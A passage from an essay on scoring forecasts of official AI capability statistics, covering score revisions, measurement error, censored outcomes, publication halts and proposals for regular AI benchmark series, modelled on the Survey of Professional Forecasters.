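Using the first figure the office publishes is quick and leaves no room for later argument, but first figures sometimes contain plain mistakes, such as a wrong answer key. A reasonable compromise is to use the figure that stands 90 days after first publication, calculated by the method in force when forecasting opened. If the office changes its method during those 90 days, the last figure under the old method would count.

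Forecasters need to know the rule before they start, or they may aim at different targets. Clements (2017) found that around a fifth of individual economic forecasters put some weight on later estimates of the figures they were predicting.

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. Two forecasters predict the highest score, and each gives a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Forecast A has a mean of 1300 points and a standard deviation of 60. Forecast B has a mean of 1150 and a standard deviation of 150. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithmic score at outcome x is:

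log score = −ln(s × √(2π)) − (x − m)² ÷ (2s²)

The first part penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises distance from the outcome. The office first reports a model's score as 1260, but after it refits its scale, the same model scores 1180.

| Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260, as first published | −5.24 | −6.20 | A |
| 1180, after the refit | −7.01 | −5.95 | B |

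At 1260, forecast A scores better than B because it is fairly close to the outcome and much more precise. At 1180, the outcome is two of A's standard deviations from its mean, so A's penalty for distance rises from 0.22 to 2.00, while B's falls from 0.27 to 0.02. B scores better once the outcome drops below about 1215, so a downward revision of about 45 points would have reversed the order.

The refit reverses the ranking under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as well as the logarithmic score. On CRPS, where lower is better, A leads by 24 to 66 before the refit and trails by 87 to 37 after it.

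Stark's rankings were steadier partly because he averaged over 92 quarters, while this example has a single outcome. Using many AI questions would help less if they all relied on the same scale, because one refit could move every outcome in the same direction. Drawing the questions from several separately built tests would reduce that risk.

### Forecasting a gap instead of a level

The forecasters could instead predict the best model's lead over a named older model. Suppose the older model has 800 points when they make their forecasts. Forecast A then becomes a lead of 500 points and forecast B a lead of 350, with the same standard deviations as before. The first published lead is 460 points.

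If the refit only moves the zero point of the scale, every model's score falls by 80 points. The best model drops to 1180 and the reference model to 720, so the lead is still 460 and A wins.

Suppose the office has dropped some tasks on which the best model did unusually well. That model falls to 1180, but the reference model stays at 800 because it was no better on those tasks than on the rest. The lead shrinks to 380, and B wins again. Subtracting a reference score removes a shift that all models share, but a change of tasks affects models differently. To correct for that change, the office needs to publish one more round of results on the old tasks.

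The reference model should have open weights, so that the office can store it and run it on new tasks, and it should be strong enough to keep solving some of them.

### Allowing for measurement error

The simplest approach is to ask forecasters to predict the published figure, including its measurement error. If a forecaster's standard deviation is 60 points for the model's true ability and 14 points for the measurement error, the forecast should have a standard deviation of √(60² + 14²), or about 62 points. The adjustment is small here, but it would be much larger for METR's time horizons, which are far less precise.

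Measurement error can distort the grades of yes-or-no forecasts more than those of forecasts of the score itself. Suppose the question is whether the best model will pass 1250 points, and its true ability is 1260. With a standard error of 14, the published figure would fall below 1250 about 24% of the time, and a correct forecast would count as completely wrong. The same error would only slightly change the grade of a forecast of the score.

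Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 1250 would not solve this. The published figure would then have to exceed 1278, and a model with a true ability of 1260 would score that high only about 10% of the time. The office could also change the outcome by running more tasks, which would narrow the interval.

### When the best model reaches the top of the test

A test can become too easy before a forecast falls due. Suppose the office's tasks cannot measure ability above 1350 points, so the office reports the best model as "at least 1350". Statisticians call this a censored outcome.

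Each forecaster's score should be the logarithm of the probability they placed above 1350. Treating the result as exactly 1350 would be unfair. A forecast C with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 60 would then get a log score of −8.14, much worse than A's −5.36, even though the model's true ability might be 1500.

| Forecast | Probability above 1350 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −1.60 |
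| B | 9% | −2.39 |
| C | 99% | −0.01 |

C wins because it gave the highest probability that the model would pass the limit. Two forecasters who both gave 99% would tie, even if one expected 1400 and the other 3000, so the test cannot show which was closer.

The SPF's probability questions have open-ended ranges. In 2019 the top range for GDP growth was anything above 5.9%, so the staff could score forecasts even after an extraordinary boom, without adding a range. A question based on METR's current tasks could likewise have a single top answer of "16 hours or more", because METR considers measurements of longer horizons unreliable.

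The parties must fix the limit before forecasting starts. With the CRPS, they should add up errors only as far as that limit, even when the outcome is below it. They should not compare log scores from censored and ordinary questions, because the ordinary score measures probability per point on the scale, while the censored score measures the probability of a whole range. Forecast A's score of −1.60 at "at least 1350" therefore does not mean it did better there than at 1260, where it scored −5.24. Only comparisons between forecasters on the same question are meaningful.

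### If publication stops

CAISI's reported halt in June 2026 shows why a forecasting question needs a fallback. The usual solution is to cancel the question, but this can bias the record if the office is more likely to withhold some results than others.

Cancelling questions whose results are withheld can reward forecasters who expected less progress. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether a model will pass a given score, and the answer is yes for 50 of them. The office withholds 25 of those 50 results because they reveal dangerous capabilities, so those questions are cancelled. Only a third of the remaining 75 questions have the answer yes. A forecaster who said 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 on those 75, even though 50% was the correct rate across all 100. A forecaster who said 33% every time gets 0.22, which is better.

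A fallback could therefore work in stages. If the report is late, the parties wait up to six months. If it still hasn't appeared, they use a named second series, perhaps from another government's institute or a private group. Each forecaster should submit a separate forecast for that series at the start, so that nobody has to convert one scale into another. The parties would cancel the question only if both series failed, and publish the number of cancelled questions alongside the scores.

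Forecasters could also give a probability that the office will publish on time. Those answers would show whether they already expected a halt in publication when they made their other forecasts.

### Objections to using official figures

Developers may train their models for the official test, especially if customers or investors follow the results. This makes the score a worse guide to ability, but it need not spoil a contest to predict the score, because forecasters can allow for it. Testers could check for such training with fresh tasks, which they can already use to check for leaked anchors. If scores rise much faster on the official test than on the fresh tasks, forecasters should rely less on the official figure.

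Governments may classify the results that matter most, and they have good reasons to withhold some cyber and weapons results. A regular series is therefore more likely to last if it covers less sensitive skills, such as mathematics and ordinary programming. For a sensitive result, the office could publish a cryptographic hash on the scheduled date. This is a short code computed from the file containing the result, and anyone can recompute it once the file is public. The office would have to include a long random string in the file, because otherwise an outsider could compute the hash for every possible score and find the match. When the office released the file, anyone could check that it had not changed the result. The office might never release the file, though, so the forecasting question would still need a fallback.

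The objection that the official figure may measure the wrong capability is harder to answer. A person could forecast test scores very well and still have a poor idea of how AI will affect science or employment. Adding more tests only partly fixes this, because some valuable work is hard to test. The best response is to treat a good record of forecasting an official capability series as evidence only that the forecaster understands progress on the kind of task it measures.

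Testers may also know outcomes early, and developers may know them even earlier. When forecasters reply to the SPF, nobody has an official GDP figure for the current quarter, but an AI model's score exists as soon as someone runs the test, which may be months before publication. The organisers should therefore close forecasting well before testing begins, and exclude people who work for the office or the developers from any contest with prizes. A question about models on sale in October 2027 could close in January 2027, before most of those models are finished. The drawback is that forecasters wait longer for their results.

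Finally, private series may be better than official ones. Epoch AI and METR have published results more regularly than CAISI, and forecasters already use them. Economists also use some private figures. The SPF includes corporate bond rates from Moody's, a credit rating company, and yearly forecasts of returns on the S&P 500 stock index. A private AI series that is well documented and hard to manipulate can serve as well as an official one.

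But the survey's history supports involving a public body. Two private organisations, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, started the survey. Croushore and Stark report that it folded in early 1990 after their interest declined. The Philadelphia Fed took it over, and its staff filled in the missed quarter by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made at the time. One case can't show that public bodies are always more durable, and CAISI's recent record suggests the opposite. The survey's history is still a good reason to name one public and one private series in each question.

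### Proposals for regular capability statistics

Several organisations have proposed or promised regularly published figures on AI, with different aims. The table compares five of them from a forecaster's point of view.

| Proposal | What it would measure | How often | Main gap for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Benchmark progress, research activity, inputs and effects of AI in use | Repeatedly | They would have to choose a series from a broad programme |
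| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Facts about models that developers must report, such as computing power | Through standard reporting | Mostly inputs, some of them confidential |
| OECD | Five to ten summary measures of AI against human abilities | Regularly, with monthly expert surveys planned for 2026 | Late first update and levels that rarely change |
| AISI's trends report | Success rates and task lengths in several fields | Regular editions | No second edition by late October 2026, and no model names |
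| NIST's AITE programme | Errors on hidden datasets, by named developer | At least yearly | Voluntary entry, narrow tasks and no fixed dates |

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal has the widest scope and would connect capability to its effects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan is the only one in the table based on compulsory reporting. Such reporting would help more with facts that only developers know than with capability scores.

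The OECD came closest to deliberately copying economic statistics, but its ratings give forecasters little to predict from one year to the next. The "PISA for AI" it plans for the longer term would be more useful to forecasters if it produced numerical scores and published the link error between rounds, as PISA does.

AITE needs the fewest changes before forecasters could use it, because its data are hidden and its scoring formulas are public. Forecasters would still need a publication date announced in advance, an archive of each edition of the results table in case NIST later rescores old entries, and a rule for what happens if a leading developer does not take part. Even with those changes, AITE would give outcomes only for separate, narrow tasks.

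None of the five plans appears to include a public record of forecasts alongside the outcomes. Economists have one in the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which comes with the forecasts and official figures behind each accuracy measure, so anyone who disagrees with the bank's choice of vintage can recalculate the scores with another. To make this possible for AI forecasts, a testing office would need to keep every old version of its own results available for download, but it could leave the forecasting survey to a group such as the Forecasting Research Institute.
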